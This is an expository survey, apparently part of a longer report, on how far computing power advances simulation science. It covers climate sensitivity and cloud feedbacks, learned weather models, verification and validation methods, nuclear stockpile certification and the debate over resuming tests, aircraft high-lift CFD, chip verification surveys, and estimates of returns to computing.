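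Finer grids alone explain less of the progress than the computing power they require might suggest. For forecasts several weeks ahead, ECMWF found that resolution changes had only a small effect on skill and that most of the improvement probably came from better model physics. Resolution seems to have mattered more at shorter range, since forecasts for the far north improved sharply in autumn 2000, when ECMWF introduced a 40 km grid.

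Daily scoring helps forecasters find out which changes work. Two forecasts a day give 730 tests a year, although consecutive days are not independent. Magnusson's team therefore used only every fifth day, which still gave them more than 70 cases from one year. Scores from different years must be compared carefully because some years are easier to predict than others. ECMWF investigated why its scores had stopped improving for a time even though tests of each new version had shown gains.

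Magnusson's experiment also showed that systematic errors, such as a steady drift towards too much rain, depended mainly on the model. The starting weather stops affecting a climate projection within weeks, so better starting data improve it little. Systematic errors remain, and researchers can't check a projection for 2100 against observations the next day, as they can with a weather forecast.

### Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2013

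Climate sensitivity is the rise in average surface temperature once carbon dioxide has doubled and the climate has settled. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences asked a group led by Charney to estimate it. The group's report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues), put it at 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way.

They had results from five model experiments, only one of them published. Three came from Syukuro Manabe's group in Princeton and two from James Hansen's at NASA. The warming in the models ranged from about 2 °C to 3.9 °C, partly because the two groups parameterised convection, the rising of warm, moist air, differently. Manabe's models mixed air upwards only where a layer was both saturated and unstable, while Hansen's let clouds push through dry and stable layers. The clouds probably rose too high in Hansen's models and not high enough in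 Manabe's.

Charney's group therefore took 2 °C from Manabe's models as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's models as an upper bound. To allow for other errors, they subtracted 0.5 °C from the lower bound and added 1 °C to the upper bound, which gave the range of 1.5–4.5 °C. They called the bounds "at best informed guesses".

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted this range in its 1990 report (Sousounis, 2020). The range then hardly changed for decades.

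| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| IPCC first report, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| IPCC fourth report, 2007 | 2–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| IPCC fifth report, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | none given |
| IPCC sixth report (AR6), 2021 | 2.5–4 °C | 3 °C |

If climate centres' computing power also grew tenfold every five years, it rose about six-million-fold between 1979 and 2013. The range was the same in 2013 as in 1979, but the later reports had stronger evidence for it and gave much more information about rainfall, regions and the oceans.

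### Why clouds dominate the uncertainty

Doubling carbon dioxide traps extra heat, F, in watts per square metre (W/m²). As the surface warms, the Earth sends more heat back to space. If this outflow rises by λ for each degree of warming, the balance returns when

sensitivity = F/λ

Feedbacks change λ. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat and so lowers λ. If warming thins the clouds that reflect sunlight, λ falls further.

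AR6's chapter on the subject, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), puts F at 3.93 and estimates λ from the separate feedbacks at 1.16, which gives a sensitivity of 3.4 °C. Its estimate of the cloud feedback is 0.42 W/m² per degree, with a plausible range of −0.10 to 0.94. From the low end of that range to the high end, λ falls from 1.68 to 0.64 and the sensitivity rises from 2.3 °C to 6.1 °C. Because λ is in the denominator, raising the cloud feedback changes the sensitivity more than lowering it by the same amount, so high sensitivities are harder to rule out than low ones.

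Low clouds matter most here because they reflect a lot of sunlight and trap little heat. They depend on turbulence over distances of metres to hundreds of metres. Reducing the width of a climate model's grid boxes from 200 km to 100 km takes eight times the computation, but each of these clouds still fits inside a single box.

### How AR6 narrowed the range

Forster and colleagues combined four kinds of evidence rather than simply averaging the models. They used knowledge of individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, the climates of the distant past, and relationships across models between climate sensitivity and something measurable today.

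Recorded warming gives an estimate with no detailed climate model. If the Earth has warmed by ΔT under a total forcing (the net heating from human causes) of F_now, and N is the rate at which it is still absorbing heat, then

sensitivity ≈ F × ΔT/(F_now − N)

AR6's central values of 1.29 °C, 2.72 W/m² and 0.79 W/m² give 2.6 °C. But F_now could be as low as 1.96 W/m², which would give 4.3 °C, or as high as 3.48 W/m², which would give 1.9 °C. The range is this wide largely because nobody knows exactly how much sunlight pollution particles have reflected. This calculation is only an illustration, because climate scientists partly inferred AR6's figure for human-caused warming from sensitivity itself.

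There is also reason to expect more than 2.6 °C. The pattern of sea surface warming affects clouds, and Forster and colleagues expect that pattern to change over the coming decades in a way that amplifies warming. The historical record therefore sets a firm lower limit but cannot set the upper limit by itself.

Evidence from the distant past has weaknesses too, such as uncertain ice-age temperatures, but its errors are mostly different from those in the other evidence, so combining them helps. If two independent kinds of evidence each make 6 °C four times less probable relative to 3 °C, together they make it 16 times less probable.

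AR6's likely range (at least a 66% chance of containing the true value) was 2.5–4 °C, and its very likely range (at least a 90% chance) was 2–5 °C. Computing contributed through detailed simulations of clouds in small areas, which researchers combined with satellite observations to show that low clouds over subtropical oceans amplify warming. Such work helped cut the uncertainty in the total cloud feedback by about half. But the gain came from simulating clouds in detail and checking the results against observations, and global models run on faster machines had not achieved it.

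### Tuning and the models that ran too hot

Over the same period, the range of sensitivities across models widened. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. Sensitivities ranged from 2.0 to 4.7 °C in the fifth round, CMIP5, and from 1.8 to 5.5 °C in the sixth, CMIP6 (Flynn 2020). The average rose from 3.2 to 3.7 °C, and five of the 25 CMIP6 models exceeded 5 °C.

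In *Causes of higher climate sensitivity in CMIP6 models* (2020), Zelinka, Myers and colleagues traced the higher average mainly to low clouds outside the tropics. With warming, these clouds shrank more than in the older models and their water content rose less, so they reflected less sunlight. Ten of the 27 newer models had a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, although the rise in the average was not statistically significant.

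The spread also widened because some CMIP6 models combined a strong forcing from carbon dioxide with a strong cloud feedback. In CMIP5, models in which carbon dioxide trapped more heat tended to have weaker cloud feedbacks, so the two differences partly cancelled. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks* reports that this relationship disappeared in CMIP6 and even reversed slightly.

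Forster and colleagues link some of the high sensitivities to model changes that brought simulated clouds outside the tropics closer to satellite observations. Removing one error can make a model worse overall if another error had been cancelling it, as can happen with energy and density errors in DFT.

Model tuning makes such cancellation more likely. The formulas for clouds contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as how quickly droplets turn into rain. Modellers adjust these numbers until the whole model produces a realistic climate. They have little choice, because the Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight, and a 1% error in that figure is more than half the heating from doubled carbon dioxide. An untuned model could warm or cool by more than a degree with no change in carbon dioxide.

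Some groups go further and adjust their model to match the recorded warming, as Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described in 2020. They had changed the clouds in a German model to lower its sensitivity to about 3 °C. This is a reasonable use of the evidence, but the model's match with recorded warming is then no longer an independent test.

AR6 found that some of the hot models warmed too fast in recent decades or disagreed with evidence from ancient climates. Some of the least sensitive models also fitted the ancient evidence poorly. The IPCC plotted the CMIP6 sensitivities beside its own estimate for comparison but did not use them directly as evidence. Forster and colleagues still found the hottest models useful for exploring unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

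### What the models got right

Old projections test climate models in a way that later tuning cannot affect. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. A projection can fail because its makers misjudged future emissions, even if the climate model is sound. After Hausfather's team allowed for this, 14 were consistent.

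Hansen's 1988 projection shows the difference. Its middle scenario warmed about 50% faster than the real world, mostly because it assumed a larger increase in greenhouse gases and related pollutants than occurred. Similarly, Charney's group expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year, but that growth did not last.

Their physical predictions were more accurate. All five model experiments showed the most warming near the poles, and the Arctic has since warmed much faster than the global average. The scientists also warned that the oceans could absorb enough heat to delay warming by decades. AR6 found that the oceans had taken up 91% of the extra energy stored since 1971 and that the planet was still gaining heat.

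These successes are good evidence that the models have the basic physics right, but they cannot show whether climate sensitivity is 2.5 or 4 °C. A more sensitive Earth would have warmed about as much so far if pollution had offset more of the heating. One century of warming is also a single trial that modellers cannot repeat.

### Kilometre-scale models

A grid of about 1 km would let global models simulate large storm clouds directly. Going from 16 km to 1 km means halving the spacing four times, and each halving multiplies the computation by eight, for a total of 8⁴ = 4,096 times as much. Bauer and colleagues expected future forecasting systems to need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as those of 2015 and about ten times as much power. A centre like ECMWF could afford perhaps 20 megawatts.

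Ten years later, a group led by Daniel Klocke ran a model of the atmosphere, ocean and land with 1.25 km spacing on JUPITER, a European supercomputer. Using 20,480 chips, most of the machine, the model simulated 145.7 days per day of computing. At that speed, a ten-day forecast takes about 1.6 hours, which is fast enough for daily use, but a 50-member ensemble would need 50 such runs. Simulating a century would take about 250 days, and a study of climate sensitivity needs several runs of that length, some with extra carbon dioxide and some without.

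The finer grid should improve tropical storms and heavy rain, but its effect on climate sensitivity is uncertain. Bauer and colleagues doubted that a 1 km grid would remove every error from convection, and noted that small plumes inside storm clouds may still need a parameterisation. Low clouds need an even finer grid. Going from 1.25 km to 100 m would take almost 2,000 times as much computation, even without adding vertical layers. Tuning also gets harder because each trial run takes much more computation.

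### Learned weather models

A neural network can learn to forecast from past weather without solving the equations. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, AIFS, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours, and so on. ECMWF began running AIFS alongside its physics-based model in February 2025. It reported that AIFS was more accurate than the physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July 2025, ECMWF added a version that produces ensembles.

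The 20% is a best case, and AIFS uses a coarser grid than the physics-based model, about 30 km compared with 9 km. Networks that learn to minimise average error also tend to blur storms a week or more ahead, because a smooth forecast scores better than a sharp one that puts the storm in the wrong place. Even so, neural networks took only a few years to match the results of decades of work on the equations.

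ECMWF's neural network, AIFS, depends on the centre's physics-based model. ECMWF trained AIFS largely on ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, made by running data assimilation with one version of that model over decades of old observations. AIFS also starts each forecast from a state produced by the physics-based system. The network therefore makes the forecasting step very fast but does not speed up data assimilation, which takes a sizeable part of the computing.

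Google's NeuralGCM keeps more of the physics, solving the equations for large-scale motion and using a neural network in place of the parameterisations. Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues trained it on ERA5 and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that its ensemble forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's up to 15 days ahead. It could also simulate several decades and follow the observed warming. But they supplied the sea temperatures, which already contain much of that warming, and they said it did not extrapolate to substantially different climates.

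Learned forecasting models have similar trouble with weather outside the range of their training data. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several of them with ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model was consistently more accurate, and the learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a learned model's training data. The model failed to predict cyclones of that strength, although it did better when its training data included strong cyclones from another ocean.

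A forecaster can add last year's records to the training data and check the next forecast within days, but nobody has observations of a world with twice the carbon dioxide. Developers could train a network on kilometre-scale simulations of such a world, though the network would reproduce any errors in the simulated low clouds.

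## Checking simulations of weapons, aircraft and computer chips

Many engineers, like climate modellers, rely on simulations that they can test only in part. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons by exploding them in 1992. Aircraft makers want to know how a wing stalls before a pilot flies the aircraft, and chip makers who find a mistake after manufacture have to make the chip again. Engineers in these industries have developed formal ways to check simulations, but the checks take up some of the time that simulation saves.

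### Testing a program against known answers

Oberkampf and Trucano's *Verification and validation benchmarks* divides verification into two tasks: code verification, which checks the program for mistakes, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular result.

A problem with a known answer is the best test of a program, but such problems are usually simple and may leave much of the program unused. Programmers therefore often manufacture a solution, which means choosing the answer and working backwards to the problem. Take the equation

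−u″(x) = f(x), with u = 0 at x = 0 and x = 1

which describes the temperature u along a heated rod with cold ends. The programmer chooses u = sin(πx), differentiates it twice and gets f = π² sin(πx). The program receives this f and should return the sine curve. It doesn't matter whether anybody would ever heat a rod this way.

Suppose that the program stores u at points a distance h apart and replaces u″ with [u(x+h) − 2u(x) + u(x−h)]/h². The error of this formula should shrink with the square of h. The correct answer in the middle of the rod is 1, and the program gives these values:

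| Spacing h | Computed value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.0530 | 5.30% |
| 1/8 | 1.0130 | 1.30% |
| 1/16 | 1.0032 | 0.32% |

Each halving of h cuts the error to about a quarter, as it should. If a typing mistake made every result 1% too large, the errors would be 6.4%, 2.3% and 1.3%, and would level off near 1% on finer grids. The coarsest grid alone would not be enough to tell this mistake from ordinary grid error.

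Real problems have no known answer, so engineers compare results from three grids with each other. If the error is proportional to h^p and each grid is twice as fine as the one before, then

p = log₂[(medium − coarse)/(fine − medium)]

Suppose a program computes the lift coefficient of a wing (a measure of lift that allows for speed and size) as 2.36, 2.44 and 2.46 on three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before. The differences are 0.08 and 0.02, a ratio of 4, so the observed order of accuracy, p, is log₂ 4, or 2. If the pattern continues, all further refinements together will add 0.02/3, giving about 2.467 on an infinitely fine grid. If p is far from its expected value, the program has a mistake or the grids are still too coarse.

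For a flow that changes in three dimensions and in time, halving the grid spacing takes about 16 times the computation. The two coarser runs therefore add less than 7% to the computation for the finest one, so this kind of checking takes little extra computing if the engineers already have the computing power to run a fine enough grid.

### From single effects to the whole system

A program can solve its equations correctly and still give a wrong answer because the equations leave something out, so engineers validate the equations in stages. For an aircraft, they might start with air flowing over a flat plate, then a smooth bump where the flow breaks away from the surface, a wing with its flaps down, a model of the whole aircraft in a wind tunnel, and finally a flight. The early tests isolate one effect, and engineers can repeat them with many instruments. The later tests are closer to real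 use, but their errors are harder to trace to a cause. For example, a simulation may get the total lift right only because two errors cancel.

Engineers also have to work out how errors in the inputs affect the result. An aircraft's stall speed, below which the wings can no longer hold it up, is

v = √(2W/(ρSC))

where W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C the maximum lift coefficient. Because of the square root, a 5% uncertainty in C makes v uncertain by about 2.5%, and a 1% uncertainty in W adds 0.5%. If the two are independent, the total is √(2.5² + 0.5²), or 2.55%, which is about 3 knots for a stall speed of 120 knots. Weighing the aircraft more accurately would hardly help. When there is no simple formula, engineers draw the uncertain inputs at random, run the simulation many times and measure the spread of the results. The spread leaves out approximation error,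 which is the same in every run.

Good results within the tested range don't justify using a simulation outside it. In the simplest theory of a long, thin wing, the lift coefficient is 2π times the wing's angle to the air in radians, which gives 1.1 at 10° and 2.2 at 20°. Wind-tunnel tests up to 10° would roughly confirm the theory. But at around 15° the air breaks away from the top of a typical wing, and lift falls instead of rising. More tests below 10° would not reveal this, because the air does not break away at those angles.

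### Errors in scientific software

Many scientific programs have had much less checking than this. Les Hatton, a software researcher, surveyed commercial programs in the programming languages C and Fortran with a tool that finds faults without running the program. *The quality and reliability of scientific software* (Hatton, 1993) reports an average of one fault in every 80 lines of C and one in every 130 lines of Fortran. But a fault of this kind may never affect a result, and users could reply that their software worked anyway.

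Hatton therefore compared results as well, in tests from 1990 to 1994 in which independent programs applied the same algorithms to the same data (*The T-Experiments*, 1997). Nine packages, run with the same settings, processed data from the seismic industry, which uses echoes from underground to map layers of rock. Their results differed by about 1% more for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the abstract in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021). At that rate, 40,000 lines would produce a difference of 10%, even though the industry has better quality control than most. The differences were not random, so averaging the nine results would not have removed them.

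These figures are more than thirty years old and come from one industry, so we can't use them to estimate the error in a modern climate or chemistry program. Density functional theory (DFT) programs now agree with one another far more closely, after years of systematic comparison.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

ENIAC calculations in the 1940s left the designers of the hydrogen bomb hopeful about their first design. Later calculations suggested it would not work, and a full test in 1952 showed that a different design did. By its last test, in September 1992, the United States had set off 1,030 nuclear explosions, compared with 715 for Russia and 45 for China, according to the Hoover Institution. Since then the Stockpile Stewardship Program has had to keep the weapons reliable without test explosions. According to the National Academies, the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore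 and Sandia laboratories write to the Secretary of Energy every year with their judgment of whether the weapons still work and whether tests need to resume.

Before 1992, designers adjusted numbers in their programs until a calculation matched a test, and the next test showed where the adjustment failed. Without new tests, the laboratories wanted programs that relied more on physics and could model ageing parts in three dimensions. In the mid-1990s the Energy Department started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative to obtain computers fast enough to run them. ASCI Red, at Sandia, passed one trillion FLOP per second in 1996. El Capitan, at Livermore, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸ on the same benchmark in 2024, about 1.6 million times as fast.

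The laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties in 2001. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, reviewed it a few years later. Designers list the "gates" that a weapon must pass as it explodes, such as the first stage releasing enough energy to set off the second. For each gate they estimate the margin M (the gap between the expected performance and the minimum needed) and the uncertainty U. They want M/U to be well above 1.

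Suppose the first stage is expected to release 10 units of energy and the second needs at least 6, so M is 4. If the first figure is uncertain by 1.5 and the second by 1, adding the uncertainties makes U 2.5 and M/U 1.6. Combining them as independent errors makes U √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8, and M/U 2.2. If ageing reduces the expected energy to 9, the ratios fall to 1.2 and 1.7. So the same weapon can look barely adequate or fairly safe, depending on how the designers combine the uncertainties.

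In 2009 the National Research Council judged the method sound and valuable but unfinished. The laboratories had not identified all the gates, they needed better ways to combine uncertainties, and they still relied on the judgment of experienced designers. The council also concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a proposed new warhead without a nuclear test if its design was close enough to designs they had already tested, but they still had to find a way to measure closeness. The 1,030 old tests set the range in which these simulations have been checked. A design outside that range raises the same problem as the wing at larger angles, except that the laboratories cannot check the simulation with a new nuclear test.

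Stewardship still needs physical experiments. A former official of the programme, writing in Just Security, lists materials research and subcritical experiments alongside computing. In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States tests every part of its weapons except the nuclear explosive material in the warheads, according to a news report on the University of Arizona's website.

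### The argument over resuming tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would again test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Fortune (2025) reported that he would not say whether he meant nuclear explosions or routine flights of the missiles that carry the weapons. His Energy Secretary then spoke of "noncritical explosions", which would not involve a nuclear chain reaction. According to the Star Tribune, another official, Christopher Yeaw, had said by February 2026 that the standard would be whatever China and Russia do, though he ruled out huge tests in the open air.

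Opponents argue that the existing weapons don't need tests. Frank Rose, a former official of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the stockpile, told Axios that he had seen no technical reason to test (*Trump muddles nuke-testing message*, 2025). Ernest Moniz, a former Energy Secretary, said that the laboratory directors and senior military and civilian officials had certified every year since 1996 that tests weren't needed. Even Trump's choice to head the NNSA, Brandon Williams, had told senators that he "would not advise testing" above the point where a chain reaction sustains itself, AIP reports.

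Opponents also expect other countries to gain more than the United States from a new round of tests. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), experts agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The test counts support this argument, since China's scientists have only 45 results to check their programs against. According to a National Research Council report quoted by the Hoover Institution, very small tests would be of limited value to the United States compared with the tools it already has.

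Supporters of renewed American nuclear testing argue that other countries are already testing. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, in Arms Control Today, reports that in February 2026 the American government accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, with a seismic magnitude of 2.75. China called the accusation a pretext. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, treats the magnitude as evidence of an explosion much larger than the smallest kind of test. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy adds that since 1992 the American laboratories have only extended the lives of their weapons, which release no more energy for their weight than they did then, while China has greatly improved its own.

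Both sides can be right about the technical question, because the annual certifications concern weapons that the laboratories tested before 1992, whereas the paper from the National Institute for Public Policy criticizes the lack of new ones. Policy also held back new designs, so the freeze does not prove that simulation alone was too weak to produce them. The certifications are also expert judgments that nobody has checked against a nuclear explosion.

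A simple test explosion would take six to ten months to arrange, and a full underground test 24 to 36 months, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Yeaw was still defending preparations to resume testing. On 30 September the NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

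### Aircraft and the problem of separated flow

Aircraft makers can still build models and fly prototypes, so they can measure how much testing simulation has replaced. By its own count, Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which entered service in 1982, and 11 for the 787, which entered service in 2011. But the 767 took about four years from launch to service, and the 787 took seven and a half, largely because of trouble with manufacturing and suppliers. Simulation reduced the number of wings Boeing had to build and test, but it didn't make the whole project faster.

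Most of the saving came in cruise, when air follows the surface of the wing smoothly. Engineers usually simulate it with the Reynolds-averaged equations (RANS), which describe the average flow and use a formula for the effect of turbulence. The formula becomes unreliable when turbulent air separates from the surface, as it does near a stall. Slotnick, Khodadoust and colleagues (2014) found in *CFD Vision 2030 Study*, a report for NASA on computational fluid dynamics (CFD), that this weakness had confined reliable use of simulation to a "small but important region" of flight conditions. Boeing slides from AIAA (2021), the American aerospace engineers' society, quote the finding and list the conditions in which engineers had calibrated CFD: high-speed cruise, and slow flight at ordinary angles with moderate flap settings.

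Certification by analysis would let a manufacturer use simulations in place of some of the flights that regulators require. Many of those flights test an aircraft at low speed with its flaps down, so NASA challenged its researchers to predict maximum lift as accurately as a flight test measures it, according to Aerospace America. They have aimed for an error of no more than 5%, mostly using wall-modelled large-eddy simulation, which computes the larger swirls of air directly and uses a formula only for the thin layer next to the surface. This method takes far more computation than RANS.

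*The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises what specialists at a NASA workshop in May 2025 thought of the progress. The specialists agreed that predictions of maximum lift for realistic aircraft had become much better. But nobody had yet shown that the method could predict the lift of a high-lift aircraft that researchers had not already used to validate it. The simulations still did badly where air separates from the smooth surface of a flap. At lower angles they were often less accurate than RANS, which takes much less computation.

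The main test case, a model airliner, may also have been easier than it looks. Its lift depends mostly on pressure, and some participants said that airflow over a simple bump, where friction matters more, is harder to predict. A program can therefore pass a test near the top of the hierarchy and fail one near the bottom. Most comparisons used totals such as lift, and participants wanted future comparisons to include the speed and turbulence of the air around the wing.

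Progress in checking the programs has been uneven. RANS programs can now solve their equations almost exactly for fairly complicated shapes, so when a result disagrees with the wind tunnel, engineers know that the error comes from the turbulence formula. Programs for the newer method differ in so many details that one group often cannot reproduce another's result. Groups around the world learned faster when they worked together on the same case for a year before comparing results, but this meant their answers were no longer independent or truly blind.

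Some at the workshop thought certification by analysis was still very far off, because test flights still surprise manufacturers. Chawner (2022), in *Progress Toward Realizing the CFD Vision 2030*, had likewise called the goals of the 2014 study "generally aspirational" with less than a decade to go. For now, manufacturers use the newer simulations to explain particular problems in flight and have begun to trust them for that.

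### Chips that run the design of the next chips

Early circuit designers tested a circuit by building it from separate parts on a board, called a breadboard, and measuring it. This became impractical as engineers put thousands of transistors on one chip, where wires and parts also behave differently than they do on a board. SPICE, a program developed at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s, computed the circuit's voltages and currents instead. Designers ran such programs on computers made of existing chips, so they used each generation of chips to help design the next.

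Checking chip designs remained slow even as computers got faster, because the designs also grew larger. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying a billion pairs per second would take about 10²² years. Engineers therefore test selected cases and use mathematical proofs for some parts. Simulation is also slow. A program that simulates 1,000 clock cycles per second would take 35 days to simulate one second of a 3-gigahertz chip's operation. An emulator, a machine that imitates the design in hardware, might run a million cycles per second and finish in 50 minutes.

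Chip makers check that a design does what the customer needs before anybody manufactures it. They call this functional verification, using the word more broadly than for checking that a program solves its equations. The most widely quoted figures come from a survey by Siemens, which sells verification software. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) states that the company designed the questions, commissioned Wilson Research Group to carry out the survey and analysed the answers. Siemens left its own customer list out of the sample to reduce bias, but it still has a commercial interest in showing that verification is hard.

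Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, with 604 participants, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects run late. By Amdahl's law, a project that spends half its time on verification would finish only twice as fast if all the other work became instantaneous.

First-silicon success means the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. For years, about 30–33% of engineers surveyed reported it, according to Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. The share was 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

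The drop from a third to 14.4% is hard to interpret. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns that the 2024 results aren't comparable with those of earlier surveys because participants were recruited in a new way. It says a sample provider found the 2024 participants, whereas the 2024 report describes a random sample from industry lists. The further drop to 5% is more convincing, because Siemens says it recruited participants in the same way both times. In the 2026 survey, 320 participants worked on this type of chip, so 5% is about 16 people, with a standard error of about one percentage point. However, that survey included many designers of processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips.

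Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who leads the study, does not blame any single cause. A likely contributor is an increase in failures caused by interactions between parts of a chip that work correctly by themselves. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes designs that pass every separate check and then fail when software, power control and security features interact. Testing each part more thoroughly would not find these faults, just as tests of flat plates cannot validate a whole aircraft.

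Chips have kept improving despite a low rate of first-silicon success. In years when two thirds of first versions failed, manufacturers corrected and remade them, and still produced much faster chips every few years.

### Whether checking is the main bottleneck

Sceptics argue that checking now limits simulation science more than anything else. They have a strong case for new warheads, aircraft near a stall and climate sensitivity, because the simulation has to be right under conditions where researchers have few tests or none. Enthusiasts sometimes write as if simulation had already replaced the old cycle of building and testing. InformIT's *The Power of Physics-Based Software for Engineering and Scientific Research* calls that cycle "no longer competitive" for many complex products. Its examples range from golf clubs to warships, but they don't show how much time simulation saved.

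The claim is much weaker in other fields. Weather centres can check their forecasts against the actual weather every day for free, and forecast accuracy depends more on computing power, starting data and chaos than on checking. Lattice QCD researchers waited decades for faster machines and better algorithms, although agreement on the muon calculation then took about five more years. Chemists who use DFT mainly lacked a better formula, and genome researchers lacked laboratory data.

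The evidence from chips is mixed. Verification takes about half the time in a chip project, but most of it happens on computers, so a company can speed up part of it by renting more computers. Engineers still have to decide what to test and work out why a test failed. The weapons laboratories cannot buy more nuclear tests. The speed of their fastest computer rose more than a millionfold between 1996 and 2024, but they still had the same 1,030 tests to compare its results with.

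## How much research output computing power buys

Each field covered so far has its own measure of progress, from hadron masses to days of useful forecast, but several researchers have looked for a more general one. Some relate a field's performance to the computing power it used, and others compare universities or cities that have supercomputers with those that don't. Both kinds of study usually find that more computing goes with better results, but few can show how much of the improvement computing caused.

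### Exponential growth in computing, linear gains

The broadest attempt is by Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They gathered records of computing power and performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. Their starting point is a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs:

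Y = A × L^α × K^β × C^γ

Y is output, L is labour, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, and C is computing power. A is anything else that makes the inputs more productive, including better algorithms. The exponent γ is roughly the percentage by which output rises when computing rises by 1%. This form fixes the elasticity of substitution (how easily one input can replace another) at 1, so in theory enough computing could make up for any shortage of staff. The study did not test that assumption. It treated labour and ordinary capital as nearly constant and left them in the unexplained remainder.

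Estimates of γ, the exponent on computing, ranged from 0.02 to 0.11. At 0.05, the value for chess and Go, doubling computing power raises output by 3.5%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 12%. Physical capital has a much larger exponent in studies of national income, about 0.25 to 0.4. Computing still mattered because it grew so fast. The American weather service's computing power rose by about 51% a year, or tenfold every five and a half years.

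A simpler formula also described the data well:

performance = a + b × log₁₀ C

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount, b, to the output measure, so exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains. The table gives b for each field. For proteins, the measure is the CASP accuracy score out of 100, and for oil, it is the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that were not dry. The last column comes from a stricter test that uses only changes from one observation to the next.

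| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold computing | Variation explained | Gain in the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 0.21 |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 18 | 0.30 °F less error | 73% | 0.17, not significant |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 7.5 |
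| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 |

In chess, the logarithm arises because the number of positions to evaluate multiplies with each move searched ahead. If each side had 10 possible moves, searching four moves ahead would take 10,000 evaluations and searching six ahead would take a million, so a machine ten times faster could search only one move further. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had themselves estimated a gain of 200 Elo points per tenfold increase, not far from 242.

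But how steep the diminishing returns look depends partly on the scale. Elo ratings predict results by the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between two players' ratings. A program rated 242 points above another should take 80% of the points, which is odds of about 4 to 1. A second tenfold increase in computing would make the odds against the original program about 16 to 1. Measured in odds, then, exponential growth in computing bought exponential gains. Degrees of forecast error are a more natural unit, so the weather result does not have this problem.

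Falling prices made all this computing affordable for a long time. If computing stops getting cheaper, each further third of a degree will need a machine that costs ten times as much as the last one. Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow in many areas for this reason.

### Time as a rival explanation

The study concludes from the shares in the table (49% to 94%) that computing mattered at least as much as all other factors combined in most of these fields. The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence that computing helps.

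In the weather data, computing power rose so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in its logarithm. Plotting forecast error against computing power is therefore almost the same as plotting it against the date. Observations and methods also improved over those decades, and the regression can barely separate their effects from those of faster machines.

By a rough calculation, computing power accounts for 2.6 °F of the 2.8 °F fall in the error of three-day temperature forecasts between 1972 and 2017. This assumes that computing power grew at its average rate, rising tenfold about eight times over those 45 years, and that each tenfold increase cut the error by 0.33 °F. The calculation leaves almost nothing for new observations or better methods, although ECMWF's experiments found that better starting data contributed a good deal.

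The stricter test, called first differences, checks whether performance rose more when computing power rose more, so a shared upward trend can't produce a positive result. Under this test, the estimate for chess fell from 242 to 93 Elo points and was significant only at the 10% level, and computing power explained just 3% of the variation. For weather, only the three-day forecast kept a significant effect, while the result for Go remained strong.

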